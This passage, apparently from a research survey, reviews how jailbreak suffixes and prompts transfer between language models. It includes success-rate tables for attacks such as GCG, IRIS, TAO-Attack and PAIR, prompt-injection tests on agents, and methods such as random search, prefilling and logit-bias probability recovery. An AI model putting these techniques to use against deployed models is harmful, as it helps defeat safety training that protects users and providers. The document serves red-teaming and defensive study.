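Here r is the refusal direction, h is the model's activation at the last token of the prompt, and the sum runs over the model's layers. The weight β sets the balance, and 0.75 worked best. The target string, usually "Sure, here is", was instead what the source model writes when its refusal direction is suppressed.

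They optimised suffixes on Llama-3 with a method they call IRIS, then tested them on 50 AdvBench requests left out of the search, using Llama Guard 2 as the judge. They also combined IRIS with AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts instead of choosing tokens by gradient.

| Attack, from Llama-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| GCG with IRIS | 86% | 30% | 22% | 22% |
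| AutoDAN | 72% | 14% | 60% | 56% |
| AutoDAN with IRIS | 90% | 52% | 86% | 76% |

The 76% on GPT-4o, the headline result in the paper's abstract, came from readable prompts. GCG suffixes reached 22%, still a large improvement on the 2% from ordinary GCG, and the attacker needed no access to GPT-4o beyond sending it text. The test used only 50 requests, so the true rate for these suffixes could plausibly be from about 13% to 35%. An earlier version of the work, *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (2024), reported the same 22% on GPT-4o, and 36% on GPT-4 compared with 30% in the final paper.

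Huang and colleagues also report transfer to models that reason before answering, including success rates of 48% on OpenAI's o1-preview and 66% on o3-mini. It is unclear from the abstract whether these scores came from suffixes or from readable prompts. Success was lower on HarmBench, whose requests differ more from those used in the search. On o1-mini, the rate fell from 54% on AdvBench to 43% on HarmBench with a single prompt. Trying 50 prompts raised the HarmBench rate to 71%.

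In *Guiding not Forcing*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) still described transfer between models as limited and proposed to improve it by removing unnecessary constraints from the gradient-based search.

An attacker can also get more transfer from an ordinary GCG suffix by trying it before the request as well as after it. In February 2026, Eddoubi and colleagues took the suffixes from their comparison of token positions and tested them on models other than the one they were optimized on, using GPT-4 as the judge. The table counts a success if the tokens worked in either position.

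| Source model | DeepSeek | Qwen2.5 | Mistral | Llama-2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 12% | 0% | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 | 27% | 46% | 43% | 0% | 52% |
| Mistral | 13% | 1% | 94% | 0% | 63% |
| Llama-2 | 25% | 5% | 59% | 41% | 73% |
| Vicuna | 12% | 1% | 44% | 0% | 97% |

Transfer sometimes depended heavily on where the adversarial tokens were placed in the prompt. Suffixes optimized on Llama-2 jailbroke Vicuna on 24% of requests in their original position, and on 73% when Eddoubi and colleagues also tried a second position.

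Whether a suffix transferred depended more on the target model than on the model it was found on. Vicuna gave harmful answers to more than half of the requests whichever model the suffixes came from, while Llama-2 gave none when they came from another model. Transfer will therefore look common in tests on Vicuna and almost impossible in tests on Llama-2.

GCG succeeded on only 12% of requests when it attacked DeepSeek directly, but suffixes made on Qwen2.5 succeeded on 27%. The direct search must therefore have missed many suffixes that work. For one of the image classifiers that Athalye and colleagues examined, an attack made on another model also beat the direct attack.

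In March 2026, Xu and colleagues published transfer results for TAO-Attack, their improved version of GCG. For each method, they optimised one suffix on Vicuna-7B using 25 requests and tested it on four closed models. They checked the replies first with a phrase check, then with GPT-4 Turbo, and finally with human reviewers.

| Method | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2 Flash |
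|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 30% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| I-GCG | 30% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| TAO-Attack | 82% | 8% | 6% | 4% |

TAO-Attack did far better than the other methods on GPT-3.5, an old target by then, and slightly better on GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5. On Gemini 2 it matched I-GCG. Even the 8% on GPT-4 Turbo may be too high, because the test set included the 25 requests used in the search. All the scores are multiples of two, which suggests about 50 requests. If so, half of them had already been used in the search, and the 4% on Gemini 2 represents two answers.

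A stronger attack on the source model does not necessarily transfer better. I-GCG succeeded on every request when Xu and colleagues ran it directly on Vicuna and Llama-2, but its suffix transferred no better than ordinary GCG's. IRIS also used a more recent source model than TAO-Attack, and no test has compared their suffixes on the same closed model.

### A test on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5

In June 2026, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr) tested transfer to more recent closed models. The attacks were prompt injections against AI agents in AgentDojo. Each injection contained the attacker's instruction, such as to send an email to a certain address, and GCG chose the 15 tokens before it and the 15 after it.

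Hofer and colleagues optimised the injections on Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. Some injections were specific to one task, while a universal version had to work across several. They then tried the same injections on seven other models. The test covered 20 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the attacker's instruction, which removes most of the doubt about whether each attempt was judged correctly.

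| Target model | Injections for single tasks | Universal injections |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

Within the Qwen family, the injections kept a good part of their effect on a model nearly 60 times larger than the source, Qwen3-4B. The universal injections kept more, although they had worked less often on the source. Almost none of the injections transferred to models outside the family. Hofer and colleagues included only injections that had worked at least once on Qwen3-4B, so the low scores don't come from injections that had never worked.

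The Qwen results differ from those of Meade and colleagues, who found no transfer between two sizes of Llama-2. The two studies used different tasks and different models. An injection that gets an agent to send an email may not have to overcome a refusal, since sending emails is an ordinary part of the agent's work. But it has to make the agent call the right tool with the right details, which is harder than getting a chatbot to begin a harmful answer. The figures for GPT-5 and Claude are therefore not estimates of a transferred jailbreak's success rate.

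Even TAP, which could query GPT-5 directly, succeeded in only about 5% of attempts. A low transfer rate to GPT-5 may therefore reflect the model's general resistance to prompt injection as much as any difference between it and Qwen.

If other families behave like Qwen, a company that releases a small open model may give attackers a useful surrogate for its larger closed ones. Google would be a natural test case, since it publishes the open Gemma models and sells access to Gemini. Hofer and colleagues attacked Gemma directly, but the injections they tried on Gemini came only from Qwen3-4B.

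### What the record supports for current closed models

A GCG suffix made on a small open model will probably fail against a recent closed model on most requests. Ordinary GCG succeeded between 0% and 4% of the time on GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and both Gemini Flash models, and nearly all the transferred injections failed against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The well-known high transfer rates came mainly from GPT-3.5 and the first version of GPT-4, while Claude 2 was already resistant in 2023.

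This weakens one argument for gradient-based testing, that outsiders can easily use a suffix found on an open model against a closed one. But a better search can restore a good deal of transfer, as it did with the 22% on GPT-4o, where ordinary GCG almost never works.

On this evidence, readable prompts pose a larger transfer risk than GCG suffixes. PAIR's prompts from Vicuna did much better than GCG's on GPT-4, and AutoDAN's prompts from Llama-3 did much better than GCG's on GPT-4o, with or without IRIS. A developer testing whether attacks on open models endanger a closed one should therefore include readable prompts.

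The published tests can't show what a well-funded attacker could achieve. Most searches used source models with 4 to 13 billion parameters, and several results depend on one suffix or a handful. Hofer and colleagues used Qwen3-235B as a target but never as a source. An attacker could run GCG on a much larger open model, or on several from different families, and keep the best of many suffixes. The tests also don't cover the newest closed models. They include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but those date from 2025 and their developers have released others since.

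Developers can fill these gaps more easily than outsiders. They can keep a model version fixed and run the same transferred suffixes with the filters on and off, which would answer both objections Meade and colleagues raised to tests on closed models. They can also run GCG directly on their own model and compare the results. If direct attacks succeed often while transferred ones fail, the model still has the weakness, and its safety depends partly on keeping the weights secret.

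## Why a suffix transfers or fails to

GCG uses only the source model's loss, so a suffix that also works on another model must exploit something the two models share. Researchers have looked for this common factor in the models' internal activations and in their training data. Others suspect that suffixes fail to transfer because the search fits them too closely to one model or targets too exact a reply.

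### The push away from refusal

As a language model reads a prompt, each layer represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations. In 2024 Arditi and others found a direction in these activations that strongly affects whether a chat model refuses. Subtracting it made models refuse fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. This refusal direction, r, is the difference between two averages:

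r = mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts

Both averages come from the last token of the prompt, at the layer where changing the direction most affects the model's behaviour.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, used this direction to describe what a suffix does to a request. If a is the activation for the request alone and b is the activation for the request plus suffix, then

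suffix push = a · r − b · r

orthogonal shift = length of the part of (b − a) at right angles to r

Suppose activations had only two numbers and r were (1, 0). A suffix that moved the activation from (5, 1) to (2, 5) would have a push of 3 and an orthogonal shift of 4. A large push means that the activation looks much less like that of a harmful request, at least along this direction. The orthogonal shift covers every other change. Ball and colleagues also measured a · r, which they call refusal connectivity, to see how strongly each request's activation pointed towards refusal before they added a suffix.

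They ran GCG on four open models with 100 random seeds for each of the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, which gave 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tried each suffix on the 99 requests it wasn't made for, and used logistic regression to predict which of the 990,000 combinations per model would succeed. The table gives the coefficients from the regression with all three measures.

| Measure | Qwen-2.5-3B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
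|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

Suffix push was the strongest predictor of success on every model except Vicuna. On Qwen, increasing the push by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 21 (e^3.05). With the other measures at their averages, that increase raises the predicted success rate for a typical request and suffix from about 3% to about 39%.

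The orthogonal shift is harder to interpret. When Ball and colleagues tested it alone, a larger shift was associated with more success on all four models, but in the joint analysis the association became negative on Vicuna and Llama-2. Suffixes that push hard away from refusal probably tend to change the activations in other ways too, so the push may explain why larger shifts were associated with success when tested alone.

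On Vicuna, the request mattered more than the suffix. Part of this effect may be unrelated to transfer, because the regression included harmful requests that Vicuna answers without any suffix.

As Ball and colleagues expected, a suffix made for one request worked better on another with a similar meaning, but similarity explained less than 5% of the variation in success on any of the models.

These results describe how a successful suffix works better than they explain why it transfers. The refusal direction is constructed to track refusal, so it isn't surprising that suffixes that reduce activation along it get fewer refusals. It is harder to explain why the same suffix would do this in two different models, and Ball and colleagues have less evidence on that. For suffixes transferred from Llama-3.2 to Qwen, push still predicted success, with a coefficient of 1.34. For suffixes transferred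 from Qwen to Llama-3.2, nothing was statistically significant, which they attribute to the very small number of successes.

To try to make better suffixes from these findings, they added a reward for suffix push to GCG's loss. They made 100 suffixes on Llama-3.2 for each of 20 requests and tried every suffix on all 20. The success rate rose from 1.38% to 2.14% with the best of six weights for the reward, and fell to about 1% with the two largest. A similar reward for orthogonal shift raised success from 1.45% to 2.65% in a smaller test, a gain of 24 jailbreaks in 2,000 attempts. In both tests they picked the best weight from the same results they reported, which exaggerates the benefit somewhat. Both tests used only one model, so they show a small improvement in transfer between requests but don't measure transfer between models.

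IRIS, which also uses the refusal direction, improved transfer between models much more. But it changes GCG's target string too, so the refusal direction may not explain all of the improvement.

### Models that learned from other models

Vicuna was fine-tuned on conversations with ChatGPT, and Zou and colleagues suggested that this may explain why suffixes optimized on Vicuna worked so well on OpenAI's models. A model trained on another's answers might also acquire some of its weaknesses.

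Results on commercial models only partly support the idea that a suffix transfers better to a model that Vicuna imitates. The better Vicuna suffix worked almost as well on PaLM-2, which Vicuna doesn't imitate, as on GPT-3.5, though the attack had eight chances to succeed on each PaLM-2 request. GPT-3.5 may simply have been easy to break.

A more serious difficulty is that Meade and colleagues' imitation of Llama-2-7B-Chat refused plain requests almost as reliably as the original, but GCG broke it far more quickly. Training a copy on a model's answers therefore doesn't reproduce the model's resistance to suffixes. An attacker who ran GCG on such a copy could easily find a weakness that the original lacks.

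Similar answers are therefore poor evidence of similar weaknesses. The hypothesis could still be true, since a copy can share some weaknesses with the original and have many others of its own. Researchers could test the hypothesis more easily by training several copies of one model on different proportions of another model's output and keeping everything else the same.

### Models that represent prompts alike

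Two models can also resemble each other in how they organise prompts internally. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, compared 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and found, for each prompt, the 100 others with the closest activations. They measured how similar two models are by how much their lists overlap. If two lists share 40 prompts, they contain 160 distinct prompts between them, so the overlap is 40 out of 160, or 25%.

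The researchers then applied 33 kinds of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests and sampled ten replies to each prompt from every model. They measured a jailbreak's strength on the source model by its average harm score, and counted it as a success on the target model if the best of the ten replies scored at least half the maximum. For each pair of models, they calculated the chance that a jailbreak that succeeded on the target had been stronger on the source than one that failed.

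This chance was never low for pairs of very similar models. It was also high for some dissimilar pairs, so similarity seems sufficient but not necessary for the same jailbreaks to work on both models. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. These figures measure whether success on one model predicts success on another, not how many jailbreaks transfer. A target that resisted nearly every jailbreak could still have a high figure if the few that broke it were the strongest.

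Angell and colleagues measured similarity using only harmless prompts, so they argue that the weakness lies in how models represent text in general, and not only in gaps in their safety training. When they trained a source model on a target's harmless answers, the two became more similar and jailbreaks transferred better, which suggests that similarity helps cause transfer. But the training also taught the source model to imitate the target, so the result supports the imitation hypothesis about equally well.

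Similarity may matter less when a suffix has to transfer from one developer's models to another's. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) compared similarity with GCG transfer in three families of open models. Within a family, suffixes transferred much better between more similar models (rank correlation 0.91). Across families, the correlation was −0.34, and it was also negative for three other measures of similarity. The analysis excluded some models as outliers, and a negative correlation doesn't mean that similarity protects a model. Differences in safety training could easily hide a modest effect of similarity. Still, similarity did not predict transfer across families, which is what an attacker moving from Qwen to Claude would need.

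Wertheizer and colleagues nevertheless attribute transfer to shared representations, partly because of a defence they built on that idea. They trained models so that their activations on harmful prompts differed from those of another model, and also trained them to refuse more strongly and preserve ordinary answers. On Mistral-7B, the success rate of GCG suffixes from other models fell from about 36% to 1%. When the researchers removed the part of the training that drove the activations apart, transfer still fell to zero, though the model also refused many more harmless requests. The experiment shows that the method can block transferred attacks while keeping a model useful, but it is weak evidence about why those attacks transfer, because strengthening refusals was enough to stop them.

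Models fine-tuned from the same base model are a more promising case. *One Leak Away* (2025) examined models that developers had fine-tuned from Llama-2-7B-Chat. Whether a jailbreak would work on a held-out fine-tuned model could be predicted from the original model's activations with an accuracy of around 75% or higher. That accuracy would be less impressive if nearly all or nearly none of the jailbreaks worked, since always guessing the more common result would then also do well. If the finding holds up, it matters for companies that build private products on open models, because an attacker may be able to study the public original.

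*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports a result that seems to contradict this whole account. It tested soft prompts, which are vectors (lists of numbers) that researchers feed directly into a model in place of tokens. If models represented text in the same way, a soft prompt that jailbroke one model should often jailbreak another. The paper grouped eight models by the length of the vectors they use internally, and soft prompts almost never transferred between models in the same group.

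The contradiction is probably only apparent. Angell and colleagues compared which prompts lie near each other, and two models can agree on this while using different coordinates, just as two maps can show the same streets but be oriented differently. A soft prompt is written in one model's coordinates, so it can point to a different place in another model. Text avoids this problem because each model converts it into its own coordinates.

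### Fitting a suffix too closely to its source

A suffix may overfit to the models it was optimised on, so that it works well on them but poorly on others. In Zou and colleagues' tests, transfer to closed models declined in the second half of the search, which is the usual sign of overfitting, but this result comes from a single run.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, looked for the same problem inside the prompt. They asked a model to complete a sentence about the intent of a request, then removed parts of the prompt to see how much each part affected the answer. In their example, the two words that made a request harmful accounted for 58% of the effect on Llama-2-7B-Chat. After a GCG suffix was added, those words accounted for 15% and the suffix for 63%.

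The table shows how much of the effect came from the text each attack added. For the last column, the researchers swapped the two halves of that text.

| Attack | Llama-2-7B (source) | Llama-2-13B (target) | Source, halves swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 63% | 35% | 40% |
| PAIR | 67% | 43% | 49% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that the suffix works through a fragile interaction among many tokens, which depends on the source model's exact weights. On a different model the suffix loses much of its effect, so the target can again detect the harmful words and refuse.

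The paper's numbers support the first half of this claim better than the second. On the target, the two harmful words together rose from 15% to 26%, but neutral words such as "how" and "to" rose by about as much. The harmful words therefore had no special weight on the target. The table also covers only one example of each attack, and a model's completion of a sentence about intent may not reflect what makes it refuse.

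If overfitting is the problem, an attacker should do better by searching on several requests or models at once, because the suffix then has to work under varied conditions. Hofer and colleagues' universal prompt injections, which kept more of their effect on larger Qwen models, fit this prediction. Lin and colleagues dropped the suffix. Their attack replaces words in the request with synonyms until no part of it stands out, and they report that it is effective against closed models.

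### Transfer between requests

A suffix can overfit to the request it was made for as well as to the model, though overfitting to the request seems to be a smaller problem. Ball and colleagues found some suffixes that failed on the request they were made for but worked on others, and Huang and colleagues' best suffixes worked on most of the requests they tried.

Wertheizer and colleagues took suffixes that GCG had made for one request to Mistral-7B and attached them to unrelated requests. The suffixes succeeded 51.3% of the time, and the rate varied little with the subject of either request or the loss the suffix had reached. The researchers infer that GCG keeps finding the same general way to make the model comply, whatever the request.

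This result suggests that a long search adds little to transfer between requests, though it does not show that extra optimisation does harm. It is also not evidence about overfitting to a model's weights, because the suffixes were optimised and tested only on Mistral.

How much of the 51.3% is due to the suffixes depends on how often Mistral would have answered the same requests without one. If it would have answered 20% of them, for example, the suffixes would account for only about 31 percentage points. The lack of variation would also be less striking, since requests that need no suffix will succeed with a bad one. Ball and colleagues avoided this problem in their tests of new losses by choosing 20 requests that Llama-3.2 refused without a suffix. Meade and colleagues subtracted the success rate on requests without a suffix.

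Measured transfer can vary considerably with the choice of requests. Yang and colleagues made adversarial text with an ordinary GCG loss on Llama-3-8B, using 20 requests from HarmBench. On GPT-4 it succeeded on 5.8% of the full HarmBench set but on 28.1% of requests from AIR-Bench, a set based on government regulations and company policies. On Gemma-7B the rates were 0.3% and 20.0%. AIR-Bench probably has more requests that these models will answer without any adversarial text, since the text is unlikely to have worked better on unfamiliar requests than on the kind it was made for.

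### Demanding too exact a reply

A model that began its reply with "To do [forbidden task], first" would be just as thoroughly jailbroken as one that gave GCG's target string, but the suffix would get a poor score. Yang and colleagues think that this forces the search towards suffixes that suit only the source model. They divide the loss into three parts:

L = L(opening) + L(tail) + L(pattern)

The first part of the loss covers the few tokens that show the model has begun to comply. The second covers the rest of the reply. The third is the extra loss from demanding a prescribed reply rather than the one the jailbroken model would naturally give. A jailbreak requires only the first part.

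The tail often concerns only formatting. When asked for numbered steps, Llama-3 tends to leave a blank line and put the heading in bold, whereas Llama-2 uses a single line break and plain text. A search that must match every token will put effort into overriding Llama-3's usual layout, which doesn't help on any other model.

Yang and colleagues removed the pattern part by adding a plain instruction to begin the reply with the target string, which made the target a natural response. They removed the tail by computing the loss on only the first two tokens. Because two tokens were not enough to guide the search for a suffix, they placed the adversarial tokens before the request. The table gives average success rates over three runs, with Llama-3-8B as the source model.

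| Model | GCG | Tail removed | Pattern removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (source) | 31.5% | 25.8% | 51.0% | 85.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.2% | 6.0% | 4.7% | 21.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 17.8% | 10.2% | 88.1% | 88.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.8% | 35.0% | 63.2% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4 | 5.8% | 1.3% | 10.7% | 13.5% |
| Average of all seven targets | 18.4% | 14.1% | 44.8% | 50.3% |

The average success rate on the target models nearly tripled, and most of the gain came from removing the pattern part. But Yang and colleagues removed it by adding a readable instruction, which the target models also received. The instruction may have raised the success rate directly, apart from any effect on the search. In Zou and colleagues' tests, a similar instruction made GPT-4 give more harmful answers even without a suffix. The same effect could explain much of the jump on Vicuna from 17.8% to 88.1%. Testing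 the instruction alone on each target would show how much it contributes.

The evidence on the tail is cleaner because the last two columns both include the instruction. On Llama-2, also removing the tail raised success from 4.7% to 21.0%, although the lower figure varied a lot between runs. On Vicuna it made no difference. When Yang and colleagues used Llama-2 as the source model instead, average success on the targets was 49.3% with the tail and 49.9% without it. So the tail seems to matter mainly when the source model has strong formatting habits and the target is hard to jailbreak.

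The more natural target string in IRIS may likewise be part of the reason why it transferred so much better than ordinary GCG.

### Why readable prompts may transfer differently

Readable prompts rely on skills that developers want every chat model to have, such as following a story or playing a part. An attacker who hides a request in a story can therefore expect most targets to understand it. Developers have no similar reason to train models to understand GCG's suffixes. When Yang and colleagues sent one GCG prompt to GPT-4 and Vicuna, both replied that the text was unclear or hard to understand, so the prompt failed because it was unintelligible rather than because the models refused it.

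Models from different families also usually have different vocabularies, so a target may split a pasted suffix into different tokens from the ones GCG chose. Ordinary words, by contrast, keep their meaning however a model splits them.

A later version of Angell and colleagues' *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026) reports that prompts that give the model a persona transfer far more often than prompts that put the request in a cipher. It argues that this is because natural language draws on representations that models share, while ciphers depend on quirks of a particular model. The comparison doesn't establish that GCG's gibberish behaves more like a cipher, though it might. A cipher also requires the target to decode the request, which weaker models may be unable to do.

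How an attacker finds a prompt probably also affects whether it transfers. A GCG search uses hundreds of thousands of exact losses, while PAIR uses a few dozen replies, so PAIR has fewer opportunities to overfit to the source model. PAIR's attacker model also draws on general ideas about persuasion, which don't come from the source model.

Lin and colleagues' example suggests that the difference is one of degree. PAIR's text lost 24 percentage points of its influence on the larger Llama-2, and the GCG suffix lost 28. Swapping the two halves of each text weakened both by about the same amount. A readable prompt can evidently also depend on details of the model an attacker revised it for.

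GCG suffixes and readable jailbreak prompts may work in a similar way when they succeed. *jailbreak steering generalization*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes tests of many types of jailbreak, including GCG suffixes, on four open chat models. For each type, the researchers averaged the difference between a model's activations on the jailbreak version of a request and on the plain version. Adjusting the model's activations using the average from one type helped prevent jailbreaks of other types. If suffixes and readable prompts both suppress the same internal signal, they may differ in transfer mainly because ordinary language suppresses it more reliably in an unfamiliar model.

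### How far closed models confirm the explanations

Measuring suffix push or comparing activations requires a model's weights, so nobody outside the company can do either on a closed model. The studies by Ball, Angell and Wertheizer and their colleagues therefore used only open models. On a closed model, outsiders can test an explanation only by changing an attack in a way the explanation implies should help, and seeing whether it succeeds more often.

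The overfitting and excessive-constraint explanations have both been tested on commercial models. Zou and colleagues saw transfer decline on such models, and Yang and colleagues' changes raised success on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The gain on GPT-4 was larger than the variation between runs, but the added instruction may account for part of it. For the refusal direction, the best evidence from closed models is IRIS's improvement on GPT-4o, but IRIS also used a new target string. The imitation hypothesis rests largely on early results from commercial models, and the researchers knew little about how those models had been trained.

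A company could study transfer much better on its own closed models. It could take suffixes from an open model and compare how far each one pushes the open and closed models away from refusal. A weak push on the closed model would suggest that the suffix depends on something particular to the open model. If the push were strong and the attack still failed, the company would know that some other part of its model or service had stopped it.

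## Access between full weights and text alone

GCG needs gradients only to shortlist tokens, so someone who can read a closed model's log-probabilities can still compare candidate suffixes by their loss. In 2024 several teams built attacks that used this kind of intermediate access, and providers have since removed some of it.

### Random search on log-probabilities

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, did without the gradient altogether. They put the request into a hand-written template, added a suffix of 25 tokens, and repeated these steps:

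1. Change a few neighbouring tokens at a random place in the suffix.
2. Send the prompt and read the log-probability that the reply opens with "Sure".
3. Keep the change if the log-probability rose, and undo it if not.

The search ran for up to 10,000 steps with up to ten fresh starts, though one start was usually enough. Later work calls this attack PRS (prompt and random search). *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) reports an average success rate of 89% for PRS on ten open models, compared with 28% for GCG.

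Random changes can compete with gradients because GCG's gradient is only a rough guide to which changes will help. To measure how much the gradient contributes, Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, ran their improved version of GCG on Llama-2-7B with and without gradients. After 1,000 steps, it made the model repeat the target string word for word on 94% of requests with gradients and 78% without them. The original GCG, which uses gradients but lacks the other improvements, reached 56%. One of those improvements was to begin the target string with a space, as Llama-2's own replies usually do.

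Closed models expose less information to an attacker. In 2024 OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, so an attacker could not measure progress toward "Sure" until it was among them. The log-probabilities also varied when Andriushchenko and colleagues sent GPT-4 Turbo the same prompt 1,000 times at settings meant to give repeatable results. This noise can cause a random search to keep a bad change or discard a good one.

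### What the hand-written template adds

The template tells the model to follow a list of rules, including how to begin its answer. Andriushchenko and colleagues refined the rules one at a time on GPT-3.5 Turbo. They also started searches for harder requests from a suffix that had worked on an easier one, as I-GCG later did. The table gives success rates on 50 AdvBench requests, with GPT-4 as the judge.

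| Target | Template alone | Template and random search | Search started from an easier request's suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | not needed | not needed |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | not given | 96% |
| GPT-4o, with a rewritten template | 72% | not given | 100% |

On GPT-3.5, the template alone accounted for every success. On GPT-4 Turbo, the template got the model to comply with 14 of the 50 requests, and the search added another 34. Ordinary GCG suffixes had almost never worked on GPT-4 Turbo in the transfer tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have badly underestimated an attacker with access to log-probabilities.

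The search still depends on a suitable template. On GPT-4o, the original template failed on every request, and adding random search made little difference, but a rewritten template succeeded 72% of the time without any search. Changing the template also helped against R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG. The usual template with random search succeeded only 12% of the time, while a template containing an example of a harmful answer succeeded 90% of the time alone and 100% with random search. R2D2 had learned to refuse one form of attack, and a person had to notice that another form would work.

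Random search sometimes works without a template. Sitawarin and colleagues tested a version that added only a suffix to the request, and it obtained harmful answers from Llama-2-7B on 26% of requests within 25,000 queries. Andriushchenko and colleagues reached 50% with a template, but the two teams used different judges and query budgets.

A perfect score from the GPT-4 judge also doesn't guarantee a useful answer, as Andriushchenko and colleagues acknowledge. Their template asks for numbered steps, and a vague answer in that format may look more complete than it is.

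### Interfaces that let the user begin the reply

Anthropic's interface did not return log-probabilities in 2024, so Andriushchenko and colleagues could not run random search on Claude. They first tried a prompt whose suffix they had optimised on GPT-4. It succeeded on every request to Claude 3 Sonnet and on 96% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but on none to Claude 2.1 or Claude 3 Opus.

These high rates are better evidence for the transfer of whole prompts than of suffixes alone, because the suffix came with a readable template and the attackers sampled several replies to each request. The rates therefore may not conflict with the poor transfer of GCG suffixes to closed models.

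They then used prefilling, a feature that let customers write the first words of Claude's reply. Developers use it to make a model answer in a fixed format, but an attacker can use it to make the answer begin by agreeing, which GCG needs a search to achieve. With the template and prefilling, the attack succeeded on every request to all the Claude models tested, without any search. Claude 2.1 was the most resistant, requiring up to 100 attempts per request, and the judge wrongly counted some of its replies as successes.

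Prefilling gives an attacker no information about the model's probabilities, so a threat model that lists only what an interface reveals would omit it. The threat model also has to include what the interface lets a user control.

### A local model proposes and the closed model selects

Random search wastes many queries on changes that have no chance of working. An attacker can avoid some of this waste by screening candidates on a surrogate model first. Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, divided GCG's work between two models in this way. Their attack, GCQ, keeps a collection of its best prompts so far and repeats these steps:

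1. Make 8,192 variations of the best prompt, each with one token changed.
2. Compute the loss of every variation on the surrogate and keep the best 32.
3. Score those 32 on the closed model and add the good ones to the collection.

An ordinary transfer attack relies on the surrogate to find a finished suffix. In GCQ, the surrogate only has to be better than chance at selecting promising changes, because queries to the closed model correct its errors at every step. Hayase and colleagues used the base version of Mistral 7B, which worked as a filter even though it had no safety training. Without refusals to overcome, it would have been useless as the source model for a transferred jailbreak.

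GCQ targeted GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a text-completion model, and an attack counted as a success only if the model produced the target, one of AdvBench's 574 harmful strings, exactly. GCQ succeeded on 79.6% of the strings with at most 10 cents of queries per string, and on 86.0% with at most 20 cents. Part of this success came from the starting prompt, which repeated the target string as often as space allowed and was enough by itself for 28% of the strings. When GCQ started from random tokens instead, it succeeded on only two of the first 20 strings.

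In a direct comparison on open models, suffixes optimised on Vicuna-13B never made Vicuna-7B produce the exact target string. GCQ, which used the same surrogate but also queried Vicuna-7B for its scores, succeeded 38.8% of the time. Eliciting an exact string is much harder than an ordinary jailbreak, in which any harmful answer will do, so the transfer rate of zero doesn't carry over to jailbreaks.

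Sitawarin and colleagues' attack, PAL, works similarly but also takes gradients from its surrogate, Vicuna-7B. PAL uses the surrogate to generate 128 candidates and sends 32 of them to the target. It can also train the surrogate on the target's replies during the search. The team labelled the answers by hand and limited each attack to 25,000 queries. The table lists each success rate with the average number of queries per successful attack. Llama-2 ran locally but returned only what OpenAI's interface would have shown.

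| Attack | Llama-2-7B | GPT-3.5, June 2023 version | GPT-3.5, November 2023 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 4% (66 queries) | 80% (23) | 58% (29) |
| PAL | 48% (10,700) | 78% (1,700) | 70% (3,700) |
| PAL, surrogate trained on replies | 42% (13,400) | 84% (2,800) | 74% (6,100) |

PAL's advantage over TAP is clear on Llama-2 but not on the older GPT-3.5, where the gap of four percentage points is two requests out of 50. Two of the TAP results come from an earlier paper with slightly different scoring. PAL sent the target about a hundred times as many queries as TAP, although PAL's were much shorter. A provider that watches for long runs of near-identical prompts would be more likely to notice PAL than TAP.

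### How attackers recovered hidden probabilities

GCQ and PAL need the probability of every token in a target string, including tokens too unlikely for the interface to report. Both teams recovered these values with logit bias, a setting that lets customers make chosen tokens more or less likely. An attacker sent each prompt twice, once normally and once with a bias b that pushed the wanted token into the reported list. If p₁ is the probability of the likeliest token without the bias, and q₁ and q are the probabilities of that token and the wanted one with it, then the wanted token's original probability is

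p = p₁ × (q / q₁) × e⁻ᵇ

Suppose a reply normally opens with "I" 90% of the time, and adding a bias of 10 to "Sure" changes the reported probabilities to 32% for "I" and 64% for "Sure". The original probability of "Sure" was then about 0.9 × 2 × e⁻¹⁰, or one in 12,000.

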